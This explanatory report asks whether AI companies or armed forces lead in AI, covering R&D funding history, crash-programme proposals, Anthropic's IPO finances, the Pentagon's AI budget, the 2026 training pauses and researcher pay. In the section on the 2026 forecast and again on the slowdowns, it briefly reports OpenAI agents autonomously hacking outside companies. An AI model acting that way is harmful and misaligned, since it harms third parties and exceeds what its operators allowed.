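# Commercial AI and military AI: why companies lead, and whether a Manhattan-style programme would change that

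## What the two sides claim and what "ahead" means

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given date. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and armed forces are customers of those companies. Armed forces also use AI systems built for a single military job, such as recognising a submarine by its sound. The term "military AI" covers both kinds.

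People disagree about whether companies will stay ahead. One side expects them to, because they have the revenue, computing power and researchers. The other side thinks a state could take the lead if it treated AI as the United States treated the atomic bomb in the Second World War. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, had national priority, very large funds and resources gathered under one command. A state-led effort of this kind is called a crash programme.

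In 1964 the US federal government funded 67% of American research and business funded 31%, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025). Business overtook the government in 1980, and by 2022 it funded 75% and the government 18%. The change came partly from a fall in federal funding, from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2024, according to the centre's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). It came more from growth in business funding, which rose from 0.86% of GDP to 2.54%. Even if federal funding had stayed at its 1964 share of GDP, business would have overtaken it in 2016.

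US firms spent $65 billion on AI research and development in 2023, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). All federal agencies committed $194 billion to research in every field in fiscal 2024. War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026) concludes that the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) "must now court and adapt innovation, rather than drive it". That is truer of products than of science, since the federal government still funds more basic research than business does, 40% against 34% in 2024. National totals don't show who leads in any one field, but they do show that a government wanting to run AI research today would start from a much weaker position than it had in the 1960s.

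### The case for the companies

As premises and a conclusion, the case looks roughly like this:

1. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money, a great deal of computing power, and researchers of whom there are few.
2. Companies have more of each than any armed force or government agency has.
3. Whoever has the most of these things builds the most capable models.
4. **Thus:** companies lead, and armed forces follow by buying what companies make.

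Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The least obvious part of premise 2 is the claim about researchers. The economist Sebastien Laye wrote in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that the most prominent AI researchers have mostly moved to a few commercial labs, and that nearly all the leading teams descend from just two, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If he is right, a government couldn't catch up by hiring from universities and would have to hire from the companies.

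Premise 3 usually goes unstated. It is probably true of general-purpose models, but it is much less reliable for a narrow military job, where the scarce resource may be secret data that no company has.

The conclusion that companies lead also describes only the present. Predicting that they will go on leading requires a further assumption, that no state will change who holds the money, the chips and the people. The other side disputes that assumption.

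### The case for the state

1. A state that judges the stakes high enough can raise more money than any company can.
2. It also has legal powers that companies lack. It can put its own orders first, push several companies into one project, or take them over.
3. With more money and with resources in one place, AI research would go faster.
4. **Thus:** a state that made AI a crash programme could take the lead.

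A Manhattan-style programme could take three quite different forms. The state could outspend the companies with its own laboratory, direct them through contracts and priority orders, or absorb them. Absorption would leave the same researchers at the same machines, but the state would give the orders and get the finished model first. Whether to call that military AI overtaking commercial AI is partly a choice of words, which people on both sides overlook.

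Premise 3 needs the most defence. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) worked out when it would hold, using nuclear physics as their example. If the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on the military uses of the atom in 1932, it probably still would have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet broken the problem into parts, such as enriching uranium or shaping explosives, that separate teams could work on at the same time. By 1942 physicists had done that, so more money could speed up the work. Levin and Maas call this condition a "runway".

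In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI had most likely not reached its runway, partly because no AI lab had even a few billion dollars a year. Five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion and could have provided that much, but no one had made a convincing case to them. In 2023 alone, US firms spent many times that amount on AI research. This shows only that investors believe there is a runway, and they can be wrong. But it is also a problem for the state's case, because Levin and Maas pictured governments as the ones able to sprint, and companies did so first.

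Two documents popularised the idea of a crash programme. One was *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. In a chapter called *The Project*, he forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches or beats people at every kind of mental work. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the companies might end up with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, and did not expect them to be literally nationalised.

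Aschenbrenner's case for a state project was that private companies can't keep Chinese spies from stealing their models, that no chief executive should command something with the force of a weapon of mass destruction, and that rival companies would cut corners on safety. His case had little to do with governments being good at building AI. He wrote that he would almost never favour heavy state involvement in technology, and he expected the state to be late and clumsy. Someone could accept all three reasons and still doubt that a state project would produce better models than the companies would.

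The second document came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. All 12 members approved its *2024 Report to Congress* in November 2024. The report's first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It said Congress should let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and should provide the money. It also said the secretary of defense should give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top rating under the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president give defence orders priority over a company's other orders.

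The recommendation amounts to a plan for buying from companies faster and on a larger scale. It names no sum and proposes no merger. The day it appeared, a freelance journalist attacked it in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race* for resting on "threadbare evidence".

### Three meanings of "ahead"

A claim that companies are ahead of the military, or that China is ahead of the United States, can mean at least three things.

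"Ahead" most commonly means having the most capable general model. This is the model lead, and companies hold it. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, credits unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic with resolving hundreds of open problems in mathematics. When a company has not released its best model, it can have the best model in the world while its own country's soldiers use an older one, unless they have a special arrangement.

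There is also the access lead, which belongs to the side whose military users have the most capable model. Suppose an American company releases the world's best model in March, and the Pentagon gets it onto a secret network the following January. Until then, users of that network have last year's model. In May, the Chinese army receives a Chinese model that is weaker than the new American one but better than last year's. From May to January, the United States has the model lead and China has the access lead. The ten months between public release and availability to military users on that network are the fielding lag.

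The task lead belongs to whoever performs best at a particular military job. Suppose a navy trains a small model on its decades of secret sonar recordings to tell submarines from whales. That model might well beat every frontier model at the job with a tiny fraction of the computing power, because no frontier model has learned from those recordings. A country could therefore trail in general models and in the AI its officers use, and still be the best in the world at finding submarines. Aviation is a rough parallel, since nobody would judge an air force by the quality of its country's airliners. Aschenbrenner points out that Boeing may develop and sell airliners freely but can sell stealth fighters only to the government.

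The companies have a strong case that they hold the model lead, but this implies little about the task lead, at least where the data are secret. Aschenbrenner and the Commission both want the state to secure the model lead. A government that wanted only the access lead might just need to buy faster, without a crash programme.

### What counts as a Manhattan-style programme

People attach the Manhattan label to almost anything large. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, tie it down with three features:

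- the US government starts the project;
- the project consolidates private AI resources such as computing power, bringing what several companies own under one roof;
- spending on computing reaches a share of GDP like that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme at its peak.

They put the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4% of GDP, which comes to about $122 billion a year in the economy of 2025, and Apollo's at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. Their definition leaves open how secret the project would be and how much of the work private firms would do. (Berg and Ho went on to estimate that such a project could bring forward the growth of training runs by about two years. They were not predicting that it would happen.)

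Five years earlier, Levin and Maas had defined a Manhattan-level effort differently, as one with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. They took 0.4% of GDP as the peak for both historical programmes, which at the time meant about $80 billion a year, and judged that such a sum would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". That was a reasonable view in 2020, when training GPT-3, the most striking language model of that year, had cost an estimated $12 million.

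Berg and Ho found that Apollo-scale spending was about what US companies would spend on AI hardware anyway if Nvidia's sales kept to their trend. Together, the companies can therefore meet the spending feature of Epoch's definition without any government. A state would add consolidation. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's AI computing power would give the largest project four to five times what it has now. That is a big increase, but it is less than the tenfold minimum that Levin and Maas set, so a project could meet Epoch's definition without meeting theirs. Epoch's three features are the more usable definition, but the tenfold threshold is still worth keeping as a stricter check on whether a state is adding resources or only collecting existing ones.

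Some critics reject the comparison altogether. A commentary in Mint calls the bomb and AI polar opposites, because the US government initiated and oversaw the whole atomic project and understood the science. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Even if the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to AI, that doesn't show that a state couldn't start such a project now, with the companies already in place.

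### The forecast in December 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecast cannot be judged yet. He gave the date as "27/28" in one place and "late 26/27/28" in another, so the earliest date has arrived and the latest is two years away. No publicly known project has the three features Epoch describes.

One part of his scenario did happen roughly on time. He expected frightening demonstrations to change the mood in Washington, and gave AI "autonomously hacking critical systems" as a possible example. In July 2026 OpenAI agents hacked outside companies on their own, in what is known as the Hugging Face incident. The targets were not critical infrastructure, but the incident did frighten people. According to Townhall, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs then signed a letter urging the industry to slow down, and President Trump brought the heads of the companies to the White House, where they agreed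 to let third-party evaluators work inside their labs. Under this agreement with the government, the companies continued to own and run the labs.

The nearest thing to a national project in that column is the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science. Several leading developers have committed to give it $2.4 billion worth of computing power, about 2% of what a Manhattan-sized programme would spend in a year.

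Political pressure has grown, but much of it is against a race. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) wants public ownership because he thinks oligarchs can't be trusted with such a technology. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A state could end up controlling the companies to slow them down, which neither Aschenbrenner nor the Commission had in mind.

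In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney surveyed six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy about "AIR-10", an AI system able to compress ten years of progress in AI research into one. Assuming that such a system first appears in the United States by 2035, the group put the chance that a US government-led project builds and acquires it at 34%. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. Laye took these forecasts as confirmation that a new Manhattan Project was "not feasible", but a 34% chance seems too high to support that conclusion.

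The participants gave 14 of the 34 points to a government-led consortium, 9 to a single private contractor, 4 to a nationalised company, 3 to legal compulsion of a company, and 4 to a government laboratory, the form closest to the popular picture of Los Alamos. They also put the chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control such a project at 46%, and considered control by a civilian department slightly more likely. Multiplying 34% by 46% gives roughly a one-in-six chance that the first AIR-10 comes out of a project under military or intelligence control. This estimate is very uncertain because there were only eleven participants.

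## How revenue and investors' money pay for frontier AI

AI developers pay for frontier models with money from customers and investors. Current sales and the prospect of future sales attract investors. Developers spend the capital on chips and electricity to train better models, which attract more customers and, in turn, more investment. Armed forces earn no revenue from their AI, so they depend on a legislature for every round of spending.

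Anthropic's finances are the easiest to trace because it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the first leading language-model developer to do so, and had to publish its figures in a prospectus. Those figures show how a company founded in 2021 came to handle sums that only governments and the largest corporations used to handle. They are a poor guide to Google's finances, because Google can pay for models out of the profits of its other businesses.

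### What customers pay

Anthropic charges for its Claude models by subscription and by usage. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). These figures imply revenue of about $11.5 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first. Nine-month figures are usually unaudited, because auditors normally sign off on full years, but shareholders can sue a company that misstates them in a prospectus.

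Most of Anthropic's revenue growth came from customers who pay by use. They added $24.2 billion, while subscribers added $6.5 billion, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Much of the demand was for Claude Code, a tool that helps people write software.

The five largest customers together provided about a quarter of the revenue, and none provided more than a tenth. The Pentagon therefore can't have paid Anthropic more than about $3.3 billion in those nine months, and probably paid far less. Anthropic's revenue grew thirteenfold even though the two had clashed earlier in the year over the terms of military use. A company in that position can afford to refuse a military customer, which Boeing or Lockheed Martin could hardly do.

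It is harder to show that better models caused the growth, because demand for AI was rising everywhere. But customers have close substitutes. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news, compared the newest models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61, one point behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. With gaps that small, a developer that skipped a generation of models would risk losing customers to the others, so developers have little choice but to put their revenue back into training.

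### What investors add

Revenue doesn't yet cover Anthropic's costs. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, though most of it wasn't a loss of cash. A News attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of what it owed the noteholders.

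That leaves a loss of about $9.7 billion. Adding it to the revenue gives costs of roughly $43 billion, of which customers covered about three quarters. Some of the costs may also be non-cash, such as pay in shares, so the cash gap could be smaller. Investors fill the gap and also pay for expansion.

Anthropic's initial public offering in November, its first sale of shares to the public, raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called this a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June. SpaceX later sold extra shares, which brought its total to $85.7 billion, so the record depends on whether those are counted. Existing shareholders sold a small part of Anthropic's offering, and the company expected to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic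 CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

The shares on sale were about 5.8% of Anthropic, and investors paid that much for them because of what they expected the company to earn later. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* puts the company's value at about $1.75 trillion, based on the first day's closing price. That is roughly 26 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. When investors are this optimistic, a developer can raise more in a day than most defence ministries spend in a year.

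Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. All six sell chips or computing power, and Anthropic will probably spend some of their money on those products. The arrangement gives Anthropic computing power, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a payment from an ordinary customer, because the sellers are partly financing their own sales.

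### What the capital buys

Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on infrastructure and computing power in the first half of 2026 and about $5 billion more in the third quarter, according to Israel National News. It also disclosed commitments to spend about $895.4 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, including data centres, with about $70 billion due within 12 months.

At the third-quarter rate, customers would pay Anthropic about $68 billion a year. The next 12 months' computing bill would use up all of that, leaving nothing for salaries. The new capital of about $105 billion is one and a half times that year's bill, but only 12% of the whole commitment. Anthropic can meet the rest only if its revenue keeps growing fast, investors keep putting in money, or its suppliers agree to renegotiate.

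Developers use only part of this computing power to train new models. They use the rest to answer customers' requests, and they can shift some chips between the two. A government that bought the same number of chips purely for research could use more of them for training than a company does, but it would earn no income from them.

Money also pays for models that help with research. Anthropic invited METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, to review internal data and interview staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers believed that much of the speed-up came from AI. As well as selling each new model, a developer can therefore use it in its own research before the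 public release. A state laboratory that had to wait for that release would not have this early help, however much money it had.

### What the Pentagon asked for

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, the year that began in October 2026. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the request into $1.1 trillion of discretionary money, which Congress votes each year in appropriations bills, and $350 billion of mandatory money, which needs a separate law. The large AI requests are all in the mandatory part:

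- $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure";
- $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", the details of which are secret;
- $0.5 billion for projects to speed up the use of AI across the department;
- $53.6 billion, over several years, for "Drone Dominance", which covers drones, defences against drones and the logistics for both.

The first three lines come to $48.9 billion. Press accounts of the request often give higher totals of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control combined, and $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's office for autonomous systems. If those totals cover the same programmes, mandatory money makes up about 84% of the AI total and 98% of the autonomy total, and the rest would be in the ordinary budget.

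The $46 billion line is the closest the Pentagon has come to requesting its own AI industry. Until now its offices have bought graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI, in separate and poorly connected clusters. The department calls this inefficient and too expensive to continue. It instead wants government-owned data centres, some owned and operated by contractors, regional centres near military commands, and computers in shipping containers for use in the field. The plan includes a "strategic training core", so the Pentagon evidently means to train some models as well as run them. The plan doesn't specify whether these would be frontier models or smaller ones for particular jobs.

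The sums compare as follows.

| Item | Billion dollars | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | 33.2 | January to September 2026 |
| Anthropic's spending on infrastructure and computing | about 14 | January to September 2026 |
| New capital for Anthropic | about 105 | November 2026 |
| Anthropic's computing commitments | about 70 | due within 12 months |
| All of Anthropic's computing commitments | about 895 | no single end date |
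| Pentagon request, AI infrastructure | 46.0 | fiscal 2027 request |
| Pentagon request, three AI lines | 48.9 | fiscal 2027 request |

Anthropic's computing bill for the coming year is about one and a half times the Pentagon's request for AI infrastructure, and Anthropic's total commitments are about 19 times that request. The three Pentagon budget lines together equal about a fifth of the roughly $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho projected US companies would spend on AI hardware.

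These ratios are rough. Anthropic's commitments run over many years and depend on its staying solvent, and the money the Pentagon requested may also take years to spend. Berg and Ho's figure is an extrapolation of Nvidia's sales. Using the capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta (their spending on lasting assets such as data centres) would give even rougher ratios, because it is worldwide and includes assets that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

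The United States could afford to compete with a leading AI developer. The $46 billion is more than three times what Anthropic spent on infrastructure and computing in nine months. If the Pentagon put the whole sum into one training centre in one year, the centre's budget would be in the same class as a leading developer's. But the Pentagon has hundreds of other things to pay for, whereas Anthropic puts nearly everything it has into AI. The three AI lines are 3.4% of the defence request, and the Pentagon asked for about as much for critical minerals ($48.7 billion) and for munitions ($47.0 billion).

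### Whether the Pentagon will get the money

All $102.5 billion for AI and drones in the mandatory request depends on Congress passing a law separate from the yearly appropriations. Congress usually does this through reconciliation, a type of budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Otherwise, the Pentagon would have to take the money from its ordinary budget, where AI would compete with ships, aircraft and pay.

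Lawmakers were still negotiating the annual defence bill on 30 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, and the AI measures under discussion were limits on exports of advanced chips. The bill can authorise a programme, but it wouldn't by itself provide $46 billion of mandatory money. The same article reports sweeping Democratic victories in the November elections. Those victories make it less likely that Republicans could pass a $350 billion defence package on their own once the new Congress meets in January.

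The Pentagon asked in April for its largest AI investment ever, and seven months later Congress had still not finished the annual bill. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and received its money before the end of November, though investors can change their minds just as quickly.

### If investors lose patience

There were signs of this even on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that US share indexes were at seven-month lows that day. Moran describes an AI rally that had weakened because investors worried about capital expenditure and weaker demand. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investment manager whom Moran quotes, thought the market was moving on from "investment in compute at any cost" and would now judge companies by how they used their compute.

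Anthropic's shares fell below the $83 offer price within days before recovering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Revenue growth may also be slowing. By the quarterly figures calculated above, Anthropic's sales rose by about $6.8 billion from the first quarter to the second and by $5.4 billion from the second to the third. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, and the latest rise was still very large, at 47% in three months. But a company with $895 billion of commitments needs many more quarters of growth like that.

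If investors did withdraw, developers would have to cut their largest training runs, since those cost money long before they earn any. Armed forces would not necessarily take the lead as a result. A government could rent or buy the data centres and chips cheaply, and perhaps hire researchers who had lost their jobs, so a crash might well be the cheapest time to start a state programme. But it would also be a politically difficult time, because Congress would have to spend tens of billions on a technology that investors had just abandoned.

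### What the market doesn't pay for

The loop also fails to produce things that only armed forces want. Programmers, law firms and hospitals will pay for a model that writes better software or summarises documents, but not for one that can guide a drone while an enemy jams its radio signals, or recognise a missile launcher under camouflage netting. Only a few governments would buy such a product.

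General improvements in commercial models may still help the military. A model that reasons better about software will also be better at finding weaknesses in an enemy's software. So commercial revenue subsidises military tasks that resemble civilian ones but does little for others. The Pentagon's budget request roughly fits this pattern, with more money for drones and autonomy than for AI infrastructure.

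### The slowdowns of 2026

In 2026 the developers also interrupted the loop themselves for safety reasons. Some withheld finished models, and some delayed or stopped training. Withholding a finished model affects a developer's lead differently from delaying or stopping training.

Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in October that withholding it had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The decision at first hid Anthropic's lead from outsiders, then reduced it because rivals kept working.

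After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that a significant number of workloads for its Astra models would stay paused until they met stricter security rules. It also introduced monitoring of its riskiest work, which adds about 20% to that work's computing cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Unlike the cost of a pause, this cost continues for as long as the monitoring does.

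By early September Anthropic had also paused some advanced training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 12 September Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. That month OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it later said it had done at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, 2026, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*).

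On 30 November both companies published longer statements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He said the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour fits what people intend), and that no security incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the delay in full.

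Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the company. It called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and could relax the limits as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The statement announced no new pause. It also said that countries have a growing security stake in advanced AI.

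### How much the slowdowns cost the companies

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay would use up 12% to 23% of the lead over China. This assumes Chinese developers didn't also slow down, no other American company replaced Anthropic as the leading developer, and Anthropic made up none of the time.

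Anthropic will probably make up some of the time lost to the delay. UA.News reports that the company's smaller-scale research continued, and that Amodei expected this to recover part of the delay. But he had also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was reassigning more than 100 other employees. These staff changes may slow the company for longer than the delay itself.

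The six-week delay was small compared with the speed-up METR estimates. The delay didn't stop all of Anthropic's progress, but even if it had, the company would still have had 46 working weeks that year. If it was progressing twice as fast as a year earlier, it would have made about as much progress in those weeks as in 92 weeks at the previous year's pace. The delay would have reduced the speed-up from 2 times to about 1.8 times.

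Tech Trenches, a critical blog, doubts that the delay should count for much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the training begin. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus, as a risk to investors. Meanwhile it kept selling new products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The blog's author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus is legally dangerous. That seems right, so the delay is some evidence of restraint, though weak because nobody outside can verify it.

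Motives are just as hard to check. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it sometimes does, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has no real choice. Reed Albergotti, a Semafor editor quoted by UA.News, thinks slower progress would help developers' finances, because each new model costs much more than the last and investors could see a path to profit sooner. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But they also joined the MSCI stock indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy them, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

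The delay narrows the companies' lead only if someone else is training frontier models in the meantime. Chinese developers are, but as far as is publicly known, the Pentagon is not, so if Anthropic or OpenAI finishes a model later, the American military also gets it later.

This could change if the law required companies to slow down. Amodei wants Congress to let the government halt the development of dangerous models, and to stop developers from using a new model to build its successor for 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. Either policy would let the state control how fast the companies develop AI. If a law held back the companies but exempted a government laboratory,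 the laboratory could catch up without outspending them.

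## Why AI researchers gather in a few companies

A government laboratory that the law exempted from a slowdown would still need people who know how to train a frontier model, and there are very few of them. A recruiter quoted in the Korean article *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타* thinks that 1,000 people in the world, or 2,000 at most, can build and release a large general-purpose model. A headhunter in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* says only 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run. Recruiters profit from scarcity and may exaggerate it, but when ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, listed the core researchers it wanted to hire in 2024, it named only a few hundred.

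Nearly all of these people probably work for companies. The United Nations University reports that industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. The share going to industry is smaller among new graduates. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024 and 31.59% into academia.

Government's share of AI PhDs stayed below 5% in every year from 2010 to 2024. Recent pay can't be the whole explanation, because governments were failing to attract these PhDs long before anyone offered PhDs millions of dollars.

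Stanford HAI also reports that the number of new AI PhDs rose 22% from 2022 to 2024 and that all of the growth went to academia. This seems to conflict with its statement that industry's share stayed flat, since a flat share of a larger total means more people. Either way, companies' share of new PhDs has stopped growing, though they still hire about twice as many as universities do.

### What the companies pay

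OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). A few very large awards may raise that average. Many OpenAI salaries also start above $200,000.

Anthropic offers senior software engineers at its "staff" grade base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. Two of the company's visa applications for foreign technical workers list base salaries of $1.12 million and $1.38 million, according to Finance.ua's *Які зарплати отримують ІТ-фахівці, які працюють в Anthropic*.

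Larger figures are less certain. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. People at Meta said that treating such sums as normal was an exaggeration, and Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, said he hadn't received one. Meta reportedly offered Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's model team, more than $200 million over several years.

Top pay packages at Chinese internet companies reach 20 million yuan a year, or $2.78 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Wallstreetcn reports that a few people in each company's model team have packages above 100 million yuan, about $14 million.

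Shares have made some employees far richer than salaries could. Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at a fixed price, which averaged $2.91, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Investors paid $83 a share in November, so the average option was worth about $80.

Outsiders can only guess how many people this made rich, because Anthropic's filing doesn't show who holds what. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* cites an estimate by the research firm Sacra that about 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in equity they had already earned. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million. Reports also conflict on how many employees Hill estimated had at least $100 million. Cameron gives 600,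 while Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives about 50.

A researcher who joins Anthropic now gets shares at today's price and can't expect a similar gain. New awards still give people a reason to stay, because most of Anthropic's share awards vest over four years, which means employees earn them in instalments and normally lose the rest if they leave. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* gives the cost of awards that the company had not yet charged to its accounts in mid-2026, which comes to about $5 million per employee.

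### What the government pays

*The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can't Attract & Keep It*, by the US policy group ARI, describes a hypothetical graduate called Maya, who has a data science degree and two years' experience building machine-learning models. The Pentagon advertises a data scientist job for $55,000, at grade GS-7 of the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal office staff. A mid-tier technology firm offers her $145,000.

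The government would pay her $55,000 a year, which is $90,000 less than the private salary of $145,000 and only 38% of it. If neither salary rose, four years of public service would cost her $360,000. The private offer also includes equity and a signing bonus, which would widen the gap. That offer comes from an ordinary technology firm, and a frontier developer would probably offer more.

| Job | Employer | Dollars a year | What the figure covers |
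|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist, GS-7 | Pentagon | 55,000 | salary |
| Data scientist, same applicant | mid-tier technology firm | 145,000 | salary, without equity or bonus |
| Staff software engineer | Anthropic | 350,000 to 850,000 | base salary |
| Best-paid technical employee in visa filings | Anthropic | 1,380,000 | base salary |
| Average employee, 2025 | OpenAI | 1,500,000 | stock-based pay only |
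| Elite AI specialist | Chinese internet companies | up to 2,780,000 | whole package |

Promotion wouldn't close the gap, because federal law limits pay even at the top. ARI cites interviews by the research organisation RAND in which a private recruiter said their firm paid software engineers more than the legal maximum for GS-15, the highest grade, or the Senior Executive Service. Someone like Maya, with no master's degree, typically can't enter above GS-7, however good she is.

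The government also hires slowly. In ARI's example, Maya waits more than five weeks without a reply and takes the other job. A sailor who had taught himself to program would have to leave the Navy, earn a degree and reapply to get a civilian AI post, and the hiring process alone might take over a year. By contrast, in less than 20 days in June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, hired its chief and opened a new laboratory with researchers from OpenAI.

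In January 2026 the Pentagon told the armed services to use special hiring and pay powers for AI staff. Months later, ARI found that none of the services had publicly released a programme for using them. Congress could raise the pay limits in an emergency, but pay is only part of what draws researchers to the companies.

### Computing power and colleagues

Wall Street trading firms also pay some recruits more than $1 million in their first year. Herald Business' *A $1M starting salary?* reports that OpenAI, Perplexity and other AI companies tried to hire researchers from those firms by offering access to large numbers of the latest chips as well as money.

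Researchers value chips because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and only a large training run can show which ones. Wallstreetcn reports that only a few big companies and top labs have enough chips and data for researchers to gain experience training on ten thousand chips at once. Papers and code don't fully record what people learn there, such as which data they discarded or which experiments failed. Researchers therefore have to work at one of these places to gain this knowledge, and other employers can get it only by hiring people who have.

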